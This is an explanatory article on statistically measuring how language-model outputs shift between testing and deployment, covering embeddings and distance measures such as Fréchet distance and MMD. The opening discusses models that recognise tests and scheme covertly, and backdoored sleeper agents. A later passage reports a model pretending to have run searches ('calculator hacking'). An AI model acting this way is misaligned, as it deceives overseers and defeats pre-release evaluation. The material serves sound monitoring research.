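# Measuring how a model's outputs shift between training and deployment

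## What does it mean for a model's outputs to shift?

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned in training. Developers train and test a model, then deploy it for use with real users, documents and software tools. The text it produces in deployment may differ from what it produced in training and testing, and this difference is an output shift. A busy system produces far more text than anyone can read, so measuring a shift usually means statistically comparing a sample of outputs from each setting.

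Safety researchers care about such shifts because the decision to release a model rests largely on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model schemes (acts covertly against its developers' wishes) in 5% of test runs, and its developer concludes that the rate in use will stay below 10%. If the test setting itself suppresses scheming by twenty percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%. Researchers have deliberately built models whose behavior shifts, called backdoored "sleeper agents", which misbehave only when a trigger appears. Most shifts have more ordinary causes, such as new users,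 a changed setting or a cheaper way of running the model.

### Prompts and answers

Take first a model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. It reads a prompt x and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) sets out the usual definition, in which the probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, up to a special token that marks the end:

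P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a model starts half of its replies with "I" and follows that "I" with "cannot" one time in five, a tenth of its replies begin "I cannot". Even a fixed model therefore has a distribution of possible answers to each prompt, and two samples from it will differ by chance alone.

In use the model meets many prompts. Let π(x) be the share of prompt x among everything that users ask. The output distribution, meaning the probability of each possible output in that context of use, is then

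Q(y) = Σₓ π(x) P(y | x).

Q can change through a prompt shift, where people ask different things and π changes, or through a behaviour shift, where the model answers the same prompt differently and P changes. The notation follows *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tests whether companies that rent out access to a model serve the model they advertise. The test uses the same prompts for the advertised and served models, which keeps π fixed, so any difference beyond chance must come from P.

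Machine learning has older names for a similar division. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between input and correct label changes. Concept shift is only a loose match, because it concerns the correct label rather than whatever the model writes.

An invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose that 80% of an assistant's prompts concern code and 20% concern medicine, and that it refuses 1% of the code prompts and 30% of the medical ones. Its overall refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 6.8%. If medical prompts grow to half of the traffic, the rate rises to 15.5%, even though the assistant treats every prompt as before. If instead the traffic stays the same and the assistant starts refusing 73.5% of medical prompts, the rate is also 15.5%. An observer who counts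 refusals without looking at the prompts cannot distinguish these cases.

### What stands in for "training"

In the phrase "shift between training and deployment", the word "training" can refer to several quite different sets of texts. A researcher needs a reference sample, which is a set of texts to compare with the deployment sample that comes from real use, and any of these sets might be meant.

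One is the training text itself. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares 1,000 prompts of the kind developers use to fine-tune models with 1,000 that users of the same chat service sent later. It uses MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches 1 when two collections match. Pairs of collections drawn at random scored 0.96 on average, and pairs separated in time scored 0.54. That is a large change in π, but it doesn't show whether any model answered differently. Researchers can also compare a model's outputs with its training text, but a model may write differently from that text even on its first day, so a gap between the two is weak evidence that anything has shifted.

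Outputs that the model itself produced during training show instead how training changed it before deployment. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) compares successive saved versions of clinical language models with the models they started from, by how often each token occurs in their responses. Most of the change came within roughly the first two billion tokens of additional training, after which it levelled off, and the smallest models changed most.

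The most useful reference sample for a safety claim is usually the outputs from pre-release tests, because the claim rests on them. But handwritten tests full of traps differ from ordinary use in both their prompts and the cues they contain, so using them mixes the two shifts together. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI kept the prompts realistic by taking the openings of de-identified conversations with an earlier model and having the unreleased model write the next reply. They could then compare the rate of each misbehaviour in these simulated replies with the rate after release. Anyone who suspects a silent update can instead take the reference sample from the deployed service at an earlier date, an option Gao and colleagues mention.

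### How a fixed model comes to answer differently

Behaviour shift does not require new weights. A user's message reaches the model inside a wrapping: a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a set of tools, a layout, perhaps a phrase that smells of an exam. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat this wrapping as a separate variable, the context c. Write M(y | x, c) for the fixed model and μ(c | x) for how often each context accompanies prompt x. Then

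P(y | x) = Σ_c μ(c | x) M(y | x, c),

and a change in μ alone is enough to change P. One could count the system prompt as part of x and call the result a prompt shift. The convention here is that x is what the user asks, and that a change in anything the operator or the setting adds produces a behaviour shift, because the same question now gets a different answer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average over contexts cannot reveal this kind of dependence. For example, a model that shows some property in every test but never in use would score one half over an even mix of the two contexts, the same as a model that shows it half of the time in both.

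Sampling settings can also shift a model's outputs without changing its weights. Temperature, for example, is a number that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the system draws from them. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, values near 0 make the most likely token almost certain, and values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

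In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. A bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. And a new line in the system prompt had capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. When engineers later tested that line in isolation, it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The changes reached different parts of traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. At first, neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce.

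The software that organises calls to a model, its scaffold, can also affect its outputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls and then merges the results, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the model was in effect answering a different kind of question.

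The relative sizes of prompt shift and behaviour shift vary from case to case. Williams and colleagues separated the two for one release, GPT-5.4. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one. If the environments had matched perfectly, the worst error from changed prompts would have been a factor of about 2.5.

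### From text to a point in space

An auditor who can read both systems' token probabilities can compare them directly. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that many commercial services expose only finished text, and two long replies almost never match word for word even when they come from the same model. An auditor who has only the text therefore needs a way to count near matches. One way is to use an encoder, a model that converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together.

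*EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua et al., 2025) describes a small encoder from Google that illustrates the steps. The encoder splits the text into tokens and passes them through 24 layers, which update each token's representation with information from the tokens around it. The layers output a list of 768 numbers for each token. The encoder then averages these lists across all tokens (mean pooling), so that a text of any length within its limit becomes one list. Two further layers expand that list to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. Other encoders pool differently, for instance by keeping only one token's list.

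To compare two embeddings u and v, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pipelines first divide each embedding by its length, which *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes as standard practice. The cosine then equals u · v.

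For example, suppose each token's list has two numbers instead of 768, and an output has three tokens with lists (3, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their average is (2, 1), which has length √5, so scaling it to length 1 gives roughly (0.89, 0.45). If a second output averages to (1, 2), it scales to roughly (0.45, 0.89), and the cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.8.

The meaning of the 0.8 depends on how the encoder was trained. EmbeddingGemma's training pulled each query towards a passage that matched it and pushed it away from other passages. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) stresses that similarity has no meaning apart from how the encoder was trained. An encoder that learned to put paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its correct answer. This limits the study of shifts, because a common encoder won't have learned to separate safe conduct from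 unsafe conduct unless someone trained it to.

The monitored model itself can also serve as the encoder. As a language model reads or writes, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and researchers can pool these just as they would pool an encoder's. Hidden states may hold information that never reaches the text, but they make awkward summaries. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) notes that this type of model is trained to predict the next token, not to make its last hidden state summarize a sentence, and that the middle layers often did better than the final one across 32 embedding tasks. Averaging can also give the same result for texts whose tokens have quite different hidden states. *Why Mean Pooling Works* finds that encoders trained on matching pairs tend to have this problem less than the general models they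 were built from.

A more serious difficulty arises when the developer updates the monitored model. The same sentence then gets a new embedding, so a measured shift may come from the change in embeddings rather than a change in outputs. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such an update by adding noise to embeddings from two small models, without retraining a toxic-comment classifier that had learned from the original embeddings. At a noise level of 0.02, the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%. The experiment shows how a classifier can fail but gives little evidence of how often real updates cause this failure, and the paper warns that real drift may look different. The noise may also be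 stronger than the paper describes. It equates the noise with a rotation of about one degree, but its formula for the Gaussian case implies independent noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, which would rotate a unit vector by about thirty degrees.

A separate, frozen encoder keeps the measure fixed, since it gives identical text an identical embedding regardless of its source. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this property to detect unsupported claims. Its "observer" model reads the finished text without access to the internals of the model that wrote it, so the method can be applied to closed commercial systems. A frozen copy of an earlier version of the monitored model could also serve as the encoder. Both approaches miss anything that leaves no trace in the text.

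### The order of work

A measurement of output shift with embeddings runs through five steps.

1. Collect a reference sample and a deployment sample, ideally with the same prompts and several outputs for each. Gao and colleagues got useful results from an average of ten outputs for each of 25 prompts. Taking only the single likeliest answer to each prompt would have checked the peaks of the two distributions and missed the rest.
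2. Embed every output with the same encoder and the same settings. (Gao and colleagues skip this step and compare the strings themselves.)
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of points, for example between their centroids, which are the averages of each set.
4. Test the distance against chance. Two samples from an unchanged model never coincide exactly, so the researcher needs to know how large a distance luck alone would produce.
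5. Interpret the result, by reading the outputs that moved, checking whether prompts or settings changed, and scoring the outputs for particular kinds of conduct.

The fifth step is where most overstatement happens, because a distance is one number and it fits many stories.

### Different outputs, different behaviour, worse behaviour

Reports of a shift often fail to separate claims that need different evidence. The claim that outputs differ is about Q, and a change of users alone can make it true. To establish that behaviour differs, a researcher has to show that P has changed, either by holding the prompts fixed or by correcting for differences in them. Gao and colleagues did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Their result does not establish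 that the 11 were less safe or less able. A provider may have stored the weights at lower precision, or added a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets the provider recognise its own text.

P can change just because a model phrases its answers differently, so a claim about conduct needs to name a property, such as refusal or deception, and score it the same way in both samples. Vishwarupe and colleagues state the second requirement explicitly, and Gringras shows what happens when it isn't met. Safety scores on the same benchmark questions differed by some 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, but a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. The gap therefore reflects the whole procedure and cannot count as a change in the models' underlying safety. Replacing the judge with a keyword search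 for refusals would have altered four of five exploratory findings.

A distance between two sets of outputs has no sign, so it can't show whether the behaviour got worse. On identical test items for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the question-splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Anthropic's lower reasoning setting made responses faster but slightly less intelligent, a trade that seemed fair in the company's own tests but that many users did not accept.

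A small distance also doesn't show that behaviour is safe. Calculator hacking was about twenty-one times as common as Williams and colleagues had forecast, but the additional cases amounted to roughly one reply in 3,000, so a comparison of average outputs could easily miss them.

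## How is the distance between two sets of embedded outputs calculated?

The encoder turns the two samples into two sets of points, n reference points x₁, …, xₙ and m deployment points y₁, …, yₘ, where each point is a list of d numbers. A distance measures how different the two sets are as a single number. Several distances are in common use, and the choice matters because each is sensitive to only some differences between the sets.

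To compare them, suppose d = 1, so every output is a point on a line. Half of the reference outputs lie at −1 and half at +1, as they might if an assistant refused half of its requests and fully met the rest. The deployment outputs all lie at 0, as if the assistant now gave everyone the same half-answer.

### Centroid distance

The cheapest measure is the distance between the two centroids:

‖x̄ − ȳ‖, where x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n and ȳ = (y₁ + … + yₘ)/m.

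Calculating the displacement of the mean takes one pass over the data. The vector from the old average x̄ to the new average ȳ also gives the direction of the shift, and a researcher can read the outputs that lie furthest along it. In the example, both averages are 0, so the distance is 0 even though no deployment output coincides with any reference output. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) recommends reporting the displacement of the mean only as a measure of location, because it carries no information about spread.

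Random sampling error inflates this measure, as it does most others. The average of 100 outputs from the two-point reference typically differs from 0 by about 0.1, so the squared distance between the centroids of two such samples averages 0.02 even when the output distribution hasn't changed.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance takes account of spread as well as location. It reduces each cloud to a mean and a covariance matrix (a d × d table of how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together), treats the two summaries as normal distributions, and computes how far apart these are. Image researchers made it standard under the name Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, after the Inception network that embeds the pictures. The formula works equally well on text embeddings. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*,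 state it as

F² = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr √(√A B √A).

Here μ and A are the mean and covariance of one distribution, ν and B are those of the other, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the roots are matrix square roots. Papers usually report this squared quantity and call it the Fréchet distance. In one dimension it becomes (μ − ν)² + (a − b)², where a and b are the standard deviations. The reference in the example has a standard deviation of 1 and the deployment sample has 0, so F² = 1.

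If the deployment outputs instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and +1, where the reference sample has none. But the two samples have the same mean and variance, so F² = 0.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that this can happen to any distribution with some spread, because another distribution with the same mean and covariance always exists. Chen then started from 512 images of noise and adjusted them only until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The results still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7 against the reference, while 512 real photographs scored 58.6 (lower is nominally better).

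A separate weakness is that small samples bias the score upward. Real images compared with real images should score about 0, and the genuine photographs' score of 58.6 is almost all bias. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) explains the bias in one dimension with a formula. If the estimated variance differs from the true variance σ² by a small amount δ, the squared gap between the standard deviations is about δ²/(4σ²). This is positive whether the estimate is too high or too low, so the errors cannot cancel. The average of δ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, and so does the bias.

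In d dimensions the covariance matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries, and each contributes an error of this kind. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that for normal distributions, one of them known, the worst-case bias with n samples is of order d²/n, while the variance of the estimate is only of order d/n + d²/n². The usual estimate therefore tends to be wrong by a similar amount each time. For embeddings of 768 numbers, d² is about 590,000. The theory omits constant factors, so this is not an exact sample requirement, but few audits collect close to that many samples.

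Because the bias follows 1/n so regularly, a researcher can subtract most of it. An estimator called FID∞ splits N samples into one-third and two-thirds and computes

2 F²(2N/3) − F²(N/3),

in which any term of the form a/N cancels. Chen's figures show how well this can work. Real image features compared with other real ones scored 24.3 at 2,000 samples per side and 1.99 at 25,000. A straight line in 1/n through those two values reaches 0.05 at infinite sample size, very near the correct answer of 0. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to further terms of the bias. On ImageNet photographs, their second-order version needed 10,000 images to match the accuracy of FID∞ at 50,000. In some of their settings the uncorrected score was still noticeably too high at 300,000.

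In monitoring, a change in sample size can look like a change in behaviour. A developer who compares 25,000 outputs per side before release and 2,000 per side afterwards could see the score rise twelvefold even if the model has not changed. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of generated pathology images, controls for this by matching sample sizes between each comparison and its baseline. It also notes that the bias depends on the model under evaluation, so two models can swap ranks for reasons unrelated to quality. Matching therefore removes the bias due to sample size but not the bias due to differences in spread.

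The problem varies in severity. In *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation* (2026), a Fréchet score and an unbiased MMD both began to settle towards their values on the full test set with at most three hours of randomly chosen speech, though the Fréchet value on the full set may itself be somewhat biased.

A larger Fréchet distance does not necessarily mean worse outputs. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes image generators for which a stronger prompt-following setting raised both the quality scores of individual images and the images' distance from the reference.

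### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares pairs of points instead of summaries. It needs a kernel, which is a function k(a, b) that scores the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2h²)),

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. If X and X′ are independent reference outputs, Y and Y′ are independent deployment outputs, and E means the average over all possible draws, then

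MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

If the model has not changed, reference outputs are on average as similar to deployment outputs as they are to each other, and the terms cancel.

In the example, take h = 1. Two random reference outputs coincide half of the time, with similarity 1, and lie 2 apart the other half, with similarity exp(−2) = 0.135, so they average 0.568. Any two deployment outputs coincide and score 1. A reference output and a deployment output always lie 1 apart and score exp(−½) = 0.607. Altogether,

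MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.355.

With the normal deployment sample, the same calculation gives 0.568 + 0.577 − 1.101 = 0.044. This value is small but not 0, whereas the Fréchet distance was 0.

MMD is also a centroid distance in a different space. Every kernel implicitly turns each point into a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and MMD is the distance between the two sets' average lists. If the kernel is the plain product a · b, the features are the original coordinates and MMD is the ordinary centroid distance. The Gaussian kernel produces so many features that two different distributions never have the same average. Statisticians call such a kernel characteristic.

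A researcher has samples instead of averages over all possible draws. Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, give the standard unbiased estimator for samples of different sizes:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠i′} k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{j≠j′} k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the pairing of each point with itself. Such a pair always has similarity 1 and would make the outputs within each sample look more alike than they are. With four outputs per side in the example, including these pairs would raise the average estimate from 0.355 to 0.463. "Unbiased" means only that the estimate is right on average. A single draw with exactly two reference outputs at each end gives 0.211, and for two samples from the same source the estimate often falls slightly below zero.

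The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. A thousand outputs per side require about two million comparisons, which is little work for a modern computer. A hundred thousand per side require ten thousand times as many.

A more serious limitation for safety work is that rare behaviour barely changes MMD². Suppose a share ε of deployment outputs shows a new kind of behaviour and the rest are as before. Then MMD² equals ε² times the MMD² between the old outputs and the new kind. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² can never exceed 2, so the extra calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues found, in about one reply in 3,000, could contribute at most about 0.0000002.

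### Bandwidth and dimension

Most software sets h by the median heuristic, which takes the median distance between all pairs of points. In the example, with equal numbers of reference and deployment outputs, that median is 1, so the rule gives h = 1. Mitsuzawa and Garreau use the 25th percentile instead. Papers also differ on whether the kernel's formula includes the factor of 2, so readers can reproduce a bandwidth only if the paper also gives the formula.

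When h is very large, MMD essentially measures the distance between centroids. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that as h grows, MMD² approaches ‖μ − ν‖²/h², and differences in covariance enter only in terms of order 1/h⁴. Raising h from 1 to 10 in the example reduces MMD² from 0.355 to 0.00007. When h is very small, all pairs except near-duplicates have a similarity close to 0, so the estimate depends on only a few pairs.

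In hundreds of dimensions, the median bandwidth is already large in this sense. Distances between random points tend to cluster around one value, and over such a narrow range the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in the squared distance. For fifteen pairs of music collections, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that MMD² at the median bandwidth was always 0.64 to 0.67 times ‖μ − ν‖²/h², which made it in effect a rescaled centroid distance.

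They measured the consequences on embeddings of music, audio and images. In each run they drew two samples of 780 from the same collection, altered one in a known way, and recorded whether a significance test at the 5% level detected the alteration. They tried moving the whole cloud of points, shrinking it towards its mean, and rotating it about its mean. Rotation preserves the mean and the total variance but changes which coordinates vary together. They made the alterations comparable in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points must move to turn one sample into the other.

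With the median bandwidth, the test detected the move and the shrinkage in all 20 runs for every collection, but detected the rotation in at most 4. With bandwidths between about a fifth and a third of the median distance, it detected the rotation in 18 to 20 runs for music and audio. At a tenth of the median, it missed even the move in most runs. For images, no single Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation in more than 26 of 50 runs, but a kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences detected it in all 20. The median bandwidth also detected the rotation every time with 10,000 images per side. None of these collections was text, but the music encoder produces 768 numbers per item, like many text encoders.

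They also tested the cubic kernel (1 + a · b/d)³, which image researchers use under the name Kernel Inception Distance. For this kernel,

MMD² = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²,

where Δμ, ΔM₂ and ΔM₃ are the differences in the averages of the coordinates and of their products in pairs and in threes. In the example it gives 3 for the outputs at 0 but exactly 0 for the normal ones, which match the reference in all three respects. At 780 samples it missed most of the shrinkages, even though its formula includes them. Shrinkage is what a monitor would expect from a model that has become repetitive.

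A characteristic kernel does not escape this difficulty. Its guarantee is that the population value of MMD (the value with unlimited data) is zero only when the distributions are identical. Nothing in the guarantee prevents that value from being tiny. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, calculate it for two round normal clouds with standard deviation s in every coordinate, whose means differ by Δ:

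MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (h² (1 + 2s²/h²)^(d/2+1)).

Setting h = s√d, which is of the same order as the median heuristic's choice, reduces this to about ‖Δ‖²/(e s²(d + 2)), where e is 2.718. A difference of one standard deviation in 768 dimensions then gives 0.0005, barely more than the 0.0004 or so by which chance typically moves the estimate with 100 outputs per side. In one dimension, with h = s, the same difference gives 0.177, while chance moves the estimate by about 0.008. The other 767 coordinates add noise to every pairwise distance but contain no difference between the clouds.

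Whether detection gets harder as dimensions are added depends on what stays fixed. If each new dimension also contained a difference, detection would stay easy, and Reddi and colleagues attribute the good reputation of these tests partly to experiments of that kind. When they held fixed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, detection rates fell with added dimensions at every bandwidth they tried. Real embeddings seldom vary evenly across all their dimensions, which may reduce the effect. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's tests, the median bandwidth detected the rotation in all 20 runs with one music encoder whose outputs had an effective dimension of about 11. But it succeeded in only 4 of 20 runs on image features that they had reduced to an effective dimension of about 13, so a low effective dimension doesn't guarantee detection.

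A kernel with a weaker guarantee can therefore work better in practice. Gao and colleagues compared replies as text, without embedding them. One kernel they tried scores 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others. It is characteristic, but small samples of long replies may contain no identical pairs to count. Another counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. This kernel gives some pairs of different distributions a distance of zero, but it detected lowered precision and watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4% from an average of ten replies per prompt, the best of the methods they compared. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

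### Energy distance

The energy distance has the same structure as MMD but uses plain distances in place of similarities, so there is no bandwidth to choose:

Energy = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

In the example, every reference output is a distance of 1 from every deployment output, two reference outputs are 1 apart on average, and deployment outputs are 0 apart. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. For the normal deployment sample, it is 2.333 − 1 − 1.128 = 0.205.

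The energy distance is exactly equal to MMD² with the kernel k(a, b) = ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ − ‖a − b‖, because the terms in ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ cancel. Reddi and colleagues describe the general correspondence, in which every kernel has a matching distance and vice versa. The energy distance therefore takes as much computation as MMD and has the same weakness in high dimensions. According to Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, Zhu and Shao proved in 2021 that with small or moderate samples both measures respond mainly to differences in the mean and variance of single coordinates. The energy distance has no bandwidth for the researcher to choose, but this also means they can't narrow h to look for finer differences.

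### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For two samples of equal size, each reference point is paired with a deployment point so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible. That minimum is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, W². In the example, every reference point has to move by 1, so W² = 1. For the normal deployment sample, the best pairing matches its lower half with −1 and its upper half with +1, which gives W² = 0.404. The Fréchet distance is the same quantity computed for the fitted normal distributions instead of the actual points, which is why it was 0 there.

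In one dimension, the best pairing is easily found by sorting both samples and matching them in order. In many dimensions, finding the exact best pairing can take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the sample size. The points are also sparse. Among a few thousand outputs in 768 dimensions, hardly any has a close neighbour, so the distance between two samples is large even if the model hasn't changed.

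The sliced version reduces the problem to one dimension by projecting both sets of points onto a random line, then sorting and pairing the projected points. It averages the result over many random lines. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) recommends it for evaluating models because it is fast. *MIND* (2026) uses it to build an image score that doesn't require a covariance matrix. Matching the mean and covariance is not enough to bring this score to zero. The paper reports stable results from about 5,000 samples, compared with about 50,000 for FID.

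Slicing shrinks differences that lie along only a few directions. If a whole cloud moves by a vector Δ in d dimensions, W² is ‖Δ‖², but the squared distance along a random line averages only ‖Δ‖²/d. If the line in the worked example were one axis of a 768-dimensional space and the outputs were identical on every other axis, the squared sliced distance would fall from 1 to 1/768. *Sliced Orlicz-Wasserstein* (2026) proposes a variant that may suit rare behaviour better. It replaces the square with a series of faster-growing functions, which give increasing weight to the points that must move furthest. How steeply the score rises along the series indicates whether the mismatch lies in the tails.

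Each row below has a different scale, so only the two values within a row are comparable. The last column shows roughly how the number of computing steps grows with n, the number of outputs in each set. In the sliced case, L is the number of random lines.

| Measure | Deployment outputs all at 0 | Normal deployment outputs | Computing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared centroid distance | 0 | 0 | nd |
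| Squared Fréchet distance | 1 | 0 | nd² + d³ |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, h = 1 | 0.355 | 0.044 | n²d |
| Energy distance | 1 | 0.205 | n²d |
| Squared Wasserstein distance | 1 | 0.404 | n²d + n³ |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein distance | 1 | 0.404 | Ln(d + log n) |

### Comparisons on generated text

The most direct comparison on text suggests that the choice among these measures often matters less than the choice of encoder. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) compared 1,024 texts from each of 16 generators with 1,024 web texts. Twelve of the generators were trained language models, and four were crude programs that strung together common words or phrases. Franca and Tong embedded all the texts with five different encoders, reduced each embedding to 128 dimensions, and ranked the generators by Fréchet distance, energy distance, Gaussian MMD and MAUVE, the cluster-based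 similarity score. Any two of the four measures ranked the generators almost identically when the encoder was the same, with rank correlations between 0.922 and 0.997. Changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth.

The measures probably agree more here than they would in a monitoring task. Four of the 16 generators wrote nonsense, and if every measure ranks those four last, the correlations rise however the measures rank the other twelve. Ranking quite different generators is also easier than noticing a slight change in one. This agreement does not conflict with the experiments on rotated clouds, where the differences were small by design.

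One of the four programs closely resembles the worked example. It printed the same list of 400 common words repeatedly in every text. The variety of words within each text was higher than in real writing, so checking single outputs for repetition would not have revealed the problem, but all the distances between samples did. In the main benchmark, the program's Fréchet distance was 2,228, while no trained model exceeded 717.

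The same benchmark also illustrates the bias described earlier. Six of the twelve trained models had Fréchet distances between 368.8 and 372.2. The benchmark embedded the texts with GPT-2-large, which produces more dimensions (1,280) than there were texts. Much of each of these six distances is therefore likely to be bias, and their order is weak evidence of which model is closest to real text.

In a smaller comparison of centroid distance and Gaussian MMD, Mitsuzawa and Garreau tried to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements) by measuring how far a model's answer lay from five fresh answers at each of ten temperatures. They tested three models with seven kinds of internal features, using both the Gaussian kernel and the plain product, which amounts to comparing centroids. The plain product had the higher AUC in 11 of the 21 cases and the Gaussian kernel in 10. In eight cases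 the Gaussian kernel's AUC was exactly 0.500, the same as a constant score would get, possibly because the bandwidth suited those features badly. With only five answers per temperature, the Gaussian kernel's extra sensitivity brought no consistent benefit.

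## How do clusters and classifiers reveal a shift?

The distances described so far reduce a difference to one number, and most don't show which outputs produced it. To find where the difference lies as well as how large it is, researchers can sort the reference and deployment outputs into groups and compare the fraction of each set that falls in each group. They can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and then examine what it learned.

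### Counting outputs in cells

The grouping usually starts with k-means clustering, which places k centres among the embedded outputs, assigns each output to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its outputs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each centre's cell is the part of the space nearer to it than to any other centre. Calculating the share of each sample that falls in each cell reduces two sets of points in hundreds of dimensions to two short histograms.

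To compare the histograms, write pᵢ for the share of reference outputs in cell i, qᵢ for the share of deployment outputs, and mᵢ for the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ),

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the average histogram. A KL divergence taken directly from the reference histogram would become infinite as soon as one deployment output landed in a cell with no reference outputs, and averaging prevents this. JS is 0 for identical histograms and ln 2, or 0.693, for histograms that share no cell. The unit is the nat, which is the bit's counterpart for natural logarithms.

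Suppose a researcher pools an assistant's test and deployment outputs and groups them into four clusters. The fourth contains a kind of output that never appeared in testing but makes up 5% of deployment replies.

| Cell | Reference share | Deployment share | Contribution to JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0173 |

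The total divergence is about 0.018 nats, less than 3% of the maximum. It would be about the same if nothing new had appeared and about 16% of all outputs had moved from the first cell to the second. Looking at each cell's contribution distinguishes these cases. Here the fourth cell contributes 95% of the divergence, so a reviewer knows to read the outputs in that cell.

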